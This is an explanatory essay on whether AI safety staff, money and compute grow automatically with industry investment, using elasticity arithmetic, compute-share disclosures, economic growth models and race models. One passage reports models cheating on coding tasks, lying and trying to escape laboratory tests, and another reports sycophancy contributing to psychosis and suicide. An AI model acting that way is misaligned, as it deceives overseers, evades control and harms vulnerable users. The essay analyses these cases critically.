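# Whether AI safety resources grow automatically with AI capability and investment

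## What counts as safety resources and what automatic growth would mean

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. This work takes staff, money and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest happens inside frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability.

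These safety resources have grown along with the AI industry, and people disagree about why. Some expect the growth to continue automatically, because rich companies can afford safety staff, a frightened public demands them and customers want products that work. Others think competition between developers limits safety spending, however rich the developers become. A newer view is that AI systems will soon do much of the safety research, so safety effort will rise with the supply of capable AI. Deciding between these views requires counting safety resources, which is difficult.

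### Staff, money and compute

Researchers can measure safety headcount in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. The harder part is deciding whose job is safety. A team that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes is doing safety work, but it is also making a product that businesses will buy. Similarly, an engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably has probably made it both safer and more useful.

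*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. It also notes that nobody knows whether AI tools speed up safety teams as much as other teams. If the tools do speed up safety teams, ten safety researchers can do more work in 2026 than ten could in 2023.

Safety spending is even harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, found enough information to break down spending at only three notable AI companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Its categories are compute for research and development (R&D), other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, the breakdown does not even separate staff costs from the rest. Outsiders have to estimate a company's safety budget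 from guesses about headcount and pay.

Compute has the advantage of being "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Wheatley was covering Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed public reporting on how developers divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July.

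A figure like that means very little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, drew up a standard form for such disclosures as part of a plan for slowing AI development. Their hypothetical company gives 64% of its compute to capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer), 4% to other R&D, and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. Serving customers takes most of the rest. Suppose that all the "other R&D" is safety research. The safety share, meaning safety resources divided by the total they come from, is then 4% of the company's total compute or 6% of its R&D compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety raises the share of total compute to 8%.

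The line between safety and capability research is blurry too. Dean and Larsen class any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would similarly rather mislabel harmless work as capability work than miss capability work, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. These rules make sense for stopping a company from hiding capability research under another name, but they will undercount safety effort. The rule about small workloads is a particular problem because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model does. Anthropic warns that, for this reason, the compute share cannot represent its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news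 report on the September post.

A company's own count may instead be too high, since the company has an obvious reason to classify doubtful projects as safety. Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators check its numbers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) recommends that all frontier developers regularly report how they divide compute among AI R&D, safety R&D and customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. This was still a proposal in November 2026.

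### Growing with the industry, because of it, or enough

People who say that safety resources grow automatically often treat three claims as one: that these resources grow at the same time as the industry, that they grow because the industry does, and that they grow enough to keep the danger in check.

Safety resources grow automatically if the growth of AI itself causes them to grow, without a separate deliberate effort. Economists would call this endogenous growth. Comparing two growth curves can show that safety resources and the industry rise together, but not what would have happened if nobody had pushed for safety. Whether the growth is automatic is also a separate question from whether it is enough, since safety resources could rise automatically and still fall short, or could be sufficient only because a few people worked very hard to raise them.

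The causal claim is difficult to apply to philanthropy. Donors deliberately built much of the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding AI safety research years before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and its money came mainly from a co-founder of Facebook. That growth was far from automatic. A donor who gets rich from shares in an AI company and gives a tenth of the fortune to safety is a mixed case, because the growth of AI created the fortune but the donor chose to give part of it away.

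A donation is the donor's fortune multiplied by the fraction they give. If the fortune quadruples and the fraction stays at a tenth, the donation quadruples, and that rise is endogenous. If campaigners then persuade the donor to give a fifth, the further doubling is not endogenous. A donor who moves to a fifth because a new model was frightening is an in-between case, but the increase belongs with the endogenous ones because the advance of AI caused it. An increase is endogenous if it would have happened had the industry grown and nobody campaigned, though that counterfactual can't be observed. The original tenth may be partly due to earlier philanthropists who paid to build a community in which giving to AI safety is normal. In that case, only the growth from that starting level is automatic.

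### The elasticity of safety resources

The elasticity of safety resources is the percentage by which they rise when AI investment rises by one percent. A value of 1 keeps the safety share of that investment constant. Below 1 the share falls, and at 0 safety resources do not respond to investment at all. For large changes the calculation uses natural logarithms:

elasticity = ln(safety after ÷ safety before) ÷ ln(investment after ÷ investment before)

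If industry spending quadruples in a year and safety effort grows by 40%, the elasticity is ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.24. The calculation uses logarithms because growth compounds. Quadrupling takes about 139 successive increases of 1%, and an increase of 0.24% at each step compounds to about 40%. (Dividing 40% by 300% ignores compounding and wrongly gives 0.13.) The safety share changes by a factor of 1.4 ÷ 4, or 0.35, so it falls by almost two thirds. At these rates, a developer that began the year with 6% of its spending on safety would end it with 2.1%, despite spending 40% more on safety than the year before. After a second such year, its safety effort would have nearly doubled, but the share would be about 0.7%.

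The wording of a pledge can fix its elasticity in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Because that amount was set in 2023, it does not grow with the company. If the company's compute then triples every year, the pledged amount equals less than 1% of its total after three years. Gan does not compare elasticities, but also cites a 2024 paper in which Bengio and co-authors ask that safety and ethical use receive at least a third of what is spent on AI R&D. A fixed share of a growing budget has an elasticity of 1 for as long as companies honour it.

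An elasticity calculated from two growth rates still shows only that safety and the industry rise together. Suppose that in the example above, the industry's growth alone would have raised safety effort by 12%, and a recruitment drive by charities raised it by a further 25%, for a total increase of 40% (1.12 × 1.25 = 1.4). The observed elasticity is 0.24, but the automatic part is only about 0.08 (ln 1.12 ÷ ln 4).

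### How fast the industry is growing

The most useful measure of investment is what frontier developers spend on compute, because safety and capability research both use it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, with figures from November 2026, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's compute spending about threefold. The Anthropic figure is consistent with the company's filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion covers the first half of the year, which is less than the company spent in the third quarter alone.

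Epoch AI thinks both companies are expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole, but cautions that the evidence is too thin to establish a stable trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates from chip sales that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen more slowly, quadrupling between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Revenue has risen much faster. In August, Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

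The choice matters a good deal. Here is the elasticity that results if safety effort grows by the same 40% a year in every row:

| Measure of AI's growth | Growth per year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, 2026 pace | 7.5 times | 0.17 |
| Anthropic compute spending | about 4 times | 0.24 |
| OpenAI compute spending | about 3 times | 0.31 |
| Computing capacity | 2.6 times | 0.35 |
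| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 0.7 to 0.8 |

None of these reaches 1, but in the last row the safety share falls by only about a tenth a year, a much milder problem than a fall of two thirds. The compute spending of frontier developers seems the right comparison for dangers from the most capable models, but it exaggerates how far safety lags behind AI investment in general.

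### A moving target

How much a falling share matters depends on whether the work needed to make AI safe is fixed or grows with capability. If it were fixed, any steady effort would finish it eventually. In a moving-target model, the required effort, meaning the safety effort needed to avoid catastrophe at a given level of capability, rises as AI becomes more capable. Two reasons to expect this are that a stronger model can defeat safeguards that held a weaker one, and that people trust it with more. Safety resources can then grow every year and still fall further behind the required effort. Chan and colleagues define a similar idea, the "oversight gap", as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

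Gan works through such a model for a single developer. The danger in any month rises with the capability of the company's AI and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In the baseline case, the company's compute doubles every six months and safety research gets a constant 5% of it, so safety compute doubles at the same rate. The probability of losing control of AI over the scenario's 18 months is still 75%. Gan fitted the model to that figure, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it isn't evidence about the real risk. The model does show that loss of control can be likely even when safety research keeps a constant share of compute.

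The model also assumes that learning about safety depends on the *share* of compute that safety gets, not the amount. Someone hopeful about automatic growth should dispute this. If the amount mattered instead, each doubling of compute would speed up the learning, and a constant 5% share would provide considerably more protection from the same starting point. The elasticity at which safety breaks even depends on assumptions like this one and on how steeply the required effort rises.

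The value of an extra safety worker depends partly on whether the field's growth is automatic. If it mostly is, a company would probably have filled the post anyway, and any one person will soon be a much smaller share of the field. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people that grows 40% a year, one more person is a thousandth of the workforce now and less than a five-thousandth after five years. If growth depends on deliberate effort, the post might well have stayed empty. If the amount of safety work required is also rising, the extra person is more valuable than the size of the field suggests. The person's start date matters too, because automatic growth adds most of its people late, and in Gan's model early safety knowledge is worth more than late knowledge since it protects against all the danger still to come.

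## The view that wealth, fear and commerce raise safety spending by themselves

Optimists about safety spending think three mechanisms will raise it without a campaign. As people get richer, they will give up more consumption to stay alive. As AI gets visibly more powerful, they will get scared and demand precautions. And companies whose models behave well will win customers and staff, so companies will pay for the research that makes models behave well. The argument from wealth has a developed economic literature behind it. The argument from fear rests largely on how governments have reacted since ChatGPT's release, and the evidence for the commercial argument comes mostly from people who run AI companies.

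### Why richer societies buy more safety

The argument from wealth comes from research on health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) tried to explain why the share of US resources spent on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. New and expensive treatments are part of the reason, but people don't have to use them, and the health share has risen in almost every rich country despite very different insurance systems. Hall and Jones think the deeper cause is rising income. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, but another year of life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

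They describe the benefit a person gets from a year of consumption c with the formula

utility = b + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero, and b sets how good it is to be alive by comparison. The parameter γ is the percentage by which the value of one more dollar (its marginal utility) falls when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is greater than 1, utility can approach b but never exceed it.

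If γ = 2 and b = 1, utility is 1 − 1/c, and life is barely worth living at a consumption of 1. A year of life is worth 9 times annual consumption, or 90 units, at a consumption of 10, and 19 times annual consumption, or 380 units, at a consumption of 20. Consumption has doubled and the value of a year of life has more than quadrupled, so people will spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Hall and Jones projected a US health share above 30% by the middle of this century. But the share keeps rising only while spending still buys extra years. If nobody could live past 100 at any price, health spending would stop rising once people reached that age.

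In *Life and Growth* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016, Jones applied the same reasoning to dangerous research. In this "Russian roulette" model, each generation chooses whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by some percentage, but has a small probability π of killing everyone in that generation. The gamble is worth taking as long as

growth from research > π ÷ (1−π) × (value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption)

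Suppose research offers 2% growth and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. With the utility function from the last example, a generation with a consumption of 10 accepts this gamble, but one with a consumption of 30 refuses it because it has more to lose and benefits less from the extra 2%. Generations begin to refuse at a consumption of about 21. Jones also modeled a society whose researchers can develop life-saving technology. That society never stops growing, but it moves workers and scientists from consumption to safety, and its consumption may grow at 1% a year instead of a possible 4%.

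Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extended this to risks that could kill everyone at once, including the risk from AI. The draft's central equation is

annual risk = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

C is the world's total consumption and H is its total safety effort, which covers everything from laboratory containment to AI safety research. The constant k sets the overall level of danger. A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by ε percent, because a bigger economy builds more of the dangerous things, and a 1% rise in safety effort lowers the risk by β percent.

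If society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, consumption and safety effort grow at the same rate. By the equation, each doubling of both then multiplies the risk by 2^(ε−β). With ε = 1 and β = 1.2, the risk falls by 13% per doubling, so a constant share makes the world steadily safer. If β is 0.8 instead, the risk rises by 15% per doubling, and a catastrophe will eventually happen. Holding the risk steady in that case requires safety effort to grow by 1.25% (ε ÷ β) for every 1% of growth in consumption, so an elasticity of 1 would be too low.

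Aschenbrenner's optimistic result is that a society choosing its safety spending sensibly would devote a larger share of its resources to safety as it got richer, for the reason Hall and Jones gave. If ε exceeds β by a moderate amount, the risk rises at first, while people are too poor to spend much on safety, and falls later. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Pollution tends to follow it, getting worse as poor countries industrialise and better once they are rich. If ε is much larger than β and returns to safety research diminish quickly, no amount of spending prevents an eventual catastrophe. In a revised version of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) again found that the risk rises and then falls.

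### A worked example of the rising safety share

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model in a simpler form. Technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. A planner decides what fraction of this, x, people actually consume, and the rest goes on safety or on forgoing dangerous products. The risk equation becomes

annual risk = k × A^α × x^β

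Here α is the percentage by which the risk rises when technology advances by 1% and the planner's policy stays the same. The parameter β, which differs from the β in the 2019 draft, is the percentage by which the risk falls when the planner cuts x by 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α. Otherwise even a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety could not reduce the risk.

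At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor. Each dollar of consumption matters a lot to them, and the future they would be protecting is not yet worth very much. The risk therefore rises with technology. Once people are wealthy enough, the planner starts spending on safety, and the safety share climbs from then on. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. The planner has to balance the benefit of 1% more consumption against the damage from the extra risk, which is proportional to the risk times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, that benefit keeps shrinking while the value of the future levels off, so the two stay in balance only if the risk falls towards zero. When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows without limit along with consumption, and the planner tolerates a constant annual risk forever, which makes an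 eventual catastrophe certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, with α = 1 and β = 2 chosen for illustration. With those values, each 1% of technological growth eventually leads the planner to cut x by 0.6%. Here is what happens if that long-run rate applies from the moment safety spending starts:

| Potential consumption | Share spent on safety | Safety spending | Actual consumption | Annual risk (peak = 100) |
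|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 34% | 68 | 132 | 87 |
| 400 | 56% | 226 | 174 | 76 |
| 800 | 71% | 570 | 230 | 66 |

People consume more in every row and still put most of their growing wealth into safety. Between the second and third rows, potential consumption doubles and safety spending more than triples, an elasticity of about 1.7. Over the next doubling the elasticity is 1.3, and it approaches 1 as the safety share nears 100%. (In the full solution the share rises somewhat faster at first, because the value of the future is still growing.)

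This mechanism requires no unusual concern for future generations, since the planner can discount the future at an ordinary rate. Expecting to be richer also raises safety spending before the wealth arrives, because people have more to lose. The same pattern appears if the danger comes from inventing new technology rather than from having it, provided that safety measures are powerful enough to offset both effects. This version may suit AI better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly study what this implies for the speed of growth. Their December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and could easily be high, because some dangerous technology already exists and stopping growth would mean living with it indefinitely.

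### A planner who acts for everyone

All these models assume that a sensible planner controls everyone's money. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on catastrophic risks, thinks this assumes away nearly the whole problem. A commenter quoted his criticism under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced the draft. Shulman argues that if such a planner ran the world, there would be no nuclear arsenals, governments would have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and technical AI safety would already have far more funding. But even the largest country is a small part of the world, and politicians care about their own term of office. Fear of falling behind a rival can also push a country into dangerous technology, however rich it is.

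Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose twenty equal countries each choose their safety spending separately and care only about their own citizens. Each country pays the full cost of its precautions and gets a twentieth of the benefit, so it waits until the benefit to the world is twenty times the cost. With the parameters in the table and the value of the future held fixed, the countries start spending when potential consumption is about 7.4 times the level at which a world planner would have started. At 2% growth, that is a century later. Wealth still raises safety spending eventually, but it may do so far too late, because the annual risk by then is also 7.4 times as high.

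The health evidence doesn't settle whether AI safety spending will rise automatically, because a patient who pays for treatment benefits from it, while someone who pays for AI safety research mostly protects strangers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the limitation with an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of economic growth. The annual risk is A ÷ (1+t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1+t, total risk over all time is finite and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as the 1.5th power of 1+t, safety measures can't keep up and the chance is zero. Their conclusion that growth usually makes the world safer depends on policy responding to growth. They say explicitly that growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner, so the paper is not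 an argument against regulating AI.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated what a benevolent planner would pay to reduce the risk that AI capable of replacing all human labour causes human extinction. Even if the probability of extinction were low, the planner would pay a great deal, and might not build such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. They conclude that actual investment in AI safety is alarmingly low. Their calculation omits misuse and accidents, and including them would strengthen the case for spending. The large gap between actual spending and the planner's choice suggests that wealth has not produced anything like the predicted response so far, although the models allow for a period of low spending before the response begins.

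My biggest doubt about the wealth mechanism would be its speed.

Incomes in rich countries grow by around 2% a year, so potential consumption takes about 35 years to double. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's post asked why its graphs cover hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think in decades. With 2% income growth and an income elasticity of 1.7, wealth raises safety spending by about 3.5% a year. If compute spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has, the elasticity of safety spending with respect to compute spending is only about 0.025. AI could make incomes grow much faster, but the dangerous systems would then arrive with the wealth or before it.

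The theory also explains little about AI companies themselves. People value additional consumption less as they get richer, but shareholders have no similar reason to value the next billion dollars of profit less than the last. The theory better fits the employees and founders who own the shares, since they can run out of things they want to buy.

### Whether visible danger produces a response

Fear could raise safety spending much faster than wealth could. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett criticised many stories about AI catastrophe for assuming an "inattentive humanity", in which the public and governments do almost nothing until it is too late. In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, AI systems cause billions of dollars of damage and journalists forget about it within days. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react much more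 strongly than they do to an oil spill, because the harm would come from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year. Barnett thought that events in 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point.

The assumption made more sense when people expected AI to arrive suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used to describe the typical scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights and its program becomes vastly more intelligent within weeks or hours. The public could hardly react to something it had never seen. Yudkowsky also argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for acting.

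Barnett expects AI to improve continuously and noticeably over years, giving people time to study each generation of models and see how it fails. He adds that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and that they naturally care about not being killed by AI. As evidence, he cites President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI safety summit, a congressional hearing and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He gives a 60 to 90% probability that, before 2035, the United States will adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

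Barnett did not think that everything would be fine. He noted that politicians can respond strongly but badly, citing a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for lawful purposes and may have discouraged security research. He also doubted that anyone would deal with slower problems by default, such as AI systems' values drifting over the long term. He advised people working on AI risk to spend less effort on getting regulation to happen and more on making it good.

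The record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the first item on Barnett's list lasted less than 15 months. But the Trump administration later acted more as Barnett expected. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access. That concern returned under a president who had revoked his predecessor's order is decent evidence that powerful AI worries governments whoever is in office. It is weaker evidence that rules will get steadily stricter and broader, as Barnett expected. In November 2026, Amodei was still outlining what legislation might contain.

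Concern also has to turn into staff and money before it counts as safety resources. A hotline needs few people, so a better example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which a commenter on Barnett's post pointed to within a week. The government was paying people to develop tests for models that deceive their operators before it had any real case of such deception to respond to.

Barnett thought the timing of the 2023 response pointed to impressive language models as the cause, rather than any special push by effective altruists, the philanthropic movement behind much early work on AI risk. Other commenters questioned whether the response was automatic. Ulrik Horn suggested that policymakers were moving partly because effective altruists had funded institutes they trusted. Siebe Rozendal added that years of groundwork had made it easier for eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey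 Hinton to read the arguments and speak openly. Language models probably explain why governments paid attention in 2023, which counts as automatic growth. The groundwork was not automatic, but it may explain why governments paid attention to extinction and deception as well as to jobs and copyright.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that fear will come late or lead to the wrong response. By August 2025, models had cheated on coding tasks, lied, and tried to escape from laboratory tests, and the page calls the world's reaction a "collective shrug". Each incident was easy to dismiss because it was rare or happened in an artificial setting, and it was old news by the time a slightly worse one occurred. A disaster big enough to shock people would probably involve an AI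 too weak to take over, and companies could draw convenient lessons from it. For example, if terrorists tricked a model into helping them build a weapon, companies might say the solution was a smarter model that would recognize the trick.

The page's best evidence comes from biology. Experts disagree about whether COVID began with a laboratory leak, but the possibility alone should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses. Those experiments continued largely unhindered around the world, even though few researchers do them and far less would have been lost by stopping them than would be lost by restricting AI. The steps governments took in 2026 suggest that the "collective shrug" is not permanent, but they don't address the worry about responding badly.

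The page also cites the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the shock gave them the opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. On this view, a frightened public adopts whatever plan is ready. Fear would then increase the effect of earlier deliberate work on AI safety, and might achieve very little without it. Even if the response is well directed, training researchers and completing research takes time.

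### The race to the top

Commercial incentives can raise safety spending even without a scare. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions, and investors don't want to own shares in a company whose chatbot is reported to have encouraged suicide. The methods developers use to align models with human wishes often make them better products too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and more pleasant to use.

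Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a further effect that he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable, and market pressure then leads its competitors to copy it. Competitors can also use any safety techniques the company publishes, and the public can learn from its published risk analyses. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

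Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice that the company was known for. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this influence to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly implicit.

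This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers, and a researcher with several offers can be choosy. If competition for staff intensifies as the industry grows, the pressure will too. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices, and he has an obvious interest in concluding that his company makes the whole industry safer. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, whose progress speeds up everyone else.

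The market's spread of safety practices is also less automatic than the comparison with Adam Smith suggests. Somebody has to adopt a practice first, sometimes at a commercial cost, and Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also asks recruits to pass the message on. Those recruits must already care about safety, and some may do so because of the same groundwork that Rozendal credits with helping to persuade scientists and governments. Once a few committed people have started a practice, the market spreads it, which makes their effort more valuable because one company's decision can change what several others do.

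Buyers also reward only the safety they can see. A bank can check whether a model makes mistakes with invoices, but it can't easily check whether the model would deceive its operators in a situation that never comes up during the trial. A company can satisfy such customers by removing bad behaviour from view. A commenter on Barnett's post quoted Yudkowsky's joke, from a short story, that AI safety had become the field concerned with "protecting the brand safety of AI companies". *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI developers with the NASA engineers who investigated the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. The engineers traced the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, whereas AI developers typically retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

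Even visible harm doesn't always get a thorough response. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it contributed to psychosis and suicide. Customers may not push hard for a fix, because many people enjoy being agreed with.

How much this matters depends on whether the safety that customers pay for carries over to much more capable systems. Growiec and Prettner think it mostly doesn't. They distinguish reducing a chatbot's unwanted outputs from aligning the goals of an AI that could take over, and report a consensus that RLHF won't work for aligning such an AI. "Consensus" may be too strong, since a developer who trains and studies today's models also learns things that could help with later ones. But RLHF relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and a sufficiently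 capable model could produce work that its raters can't judge. A developer could then keep its customers happy without knowing whether the model was safe.

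## The view that competition keeps safety spending too low

A company that makes its models safer than customers demand pays for the extra work itself, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from it. Economists call this kind of safety a public good and expect companies to provide too little of it. Suppose some research would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, the research is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. A $1 trillion company that considers only its shareholders' money would gain a thousandth of its own value, or $1 billion. It would turn down the research at a price of $2 billion, even though the research is worth more than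 a thousand times that to the country.

Competition also discourages safety spending, because compute and researchers assigned to safety aren't available to improve the product. A company that invests heavily in safety may therefore fall behind less careful competitors.

### A race to build AI first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, wrote down a very simple model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

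score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance:

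s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless it was at the maximum. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the second team, Δ, determines how careful it can be. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If it took more precautions, the second team would prefer to gamble on overtaking it. Adding teams tends to shrink the gap between the top two, which makes the winner less careful.

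Here is the probability of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, so that capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger because teams can see when taking risks would improve their chances of winning. A team that knows it is weak takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind drops most of its precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They also found that extra teams can slightly reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, because a weak and reckless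 team is then less likely to win.

In the two-team race with full knowledge, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability of disaster from 42% to about 5%. At full enmity (e = 1), a company considers a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. That seems too strong an assumption for most companies, but it may be closer to the truth for hostile governments.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all of them. If the industry set one speed for everyone, it would accept a month's delay that cut the accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points. With three companies racing, each would accept the delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, disregard for the other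 companies' losses for 0.5, and the fear of losing the prize for the remaining 7.5.

That would make rivalry much more important than the public-goods problem, but Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that companies would put half their compute into capability research. The 7.5 is the value needed to explain such a fast race. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, companies' disregard for one another explains slightly more than half of the extra risk, on average. In both cases, the companies ignore harm to the public.

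### When risk-taking cancels extra safety spending

If safety budgets rise with company budgets, the danger can still grow. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute produces safety and performance, respectively, and A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder systems become to make safe as they grow more capable, so a positive θ makes this a moving-target model.

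A company that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies the safety of its AI by 2^(α−θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.84, so the AI becomes more dangerous even though the company has doubled its safety effort. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and the AI becomes safer.

For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α ÷ β. They checked this by solving the model at many parameter values but did not prove it. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for powerful AI. θ may be low or even negative for products like self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are safe. Jensen and colleagues also cite experiments in which larger language models became harmless about as fast as they became helpful. But those experiments were on chatbots' answers, from which we may learn little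 about keeping control of a much more capable system.

The equations also show that raising performance compute by α ÷ (θβ) percent cancels the benefit of a 1% increase in safety compute. With θ = 1.5, a 6.6% increase in performance compute cancels a 10% increase in safety compute. A developer could easily take this extra risk if better safeguards made a more powerful model seem acceptable to build.

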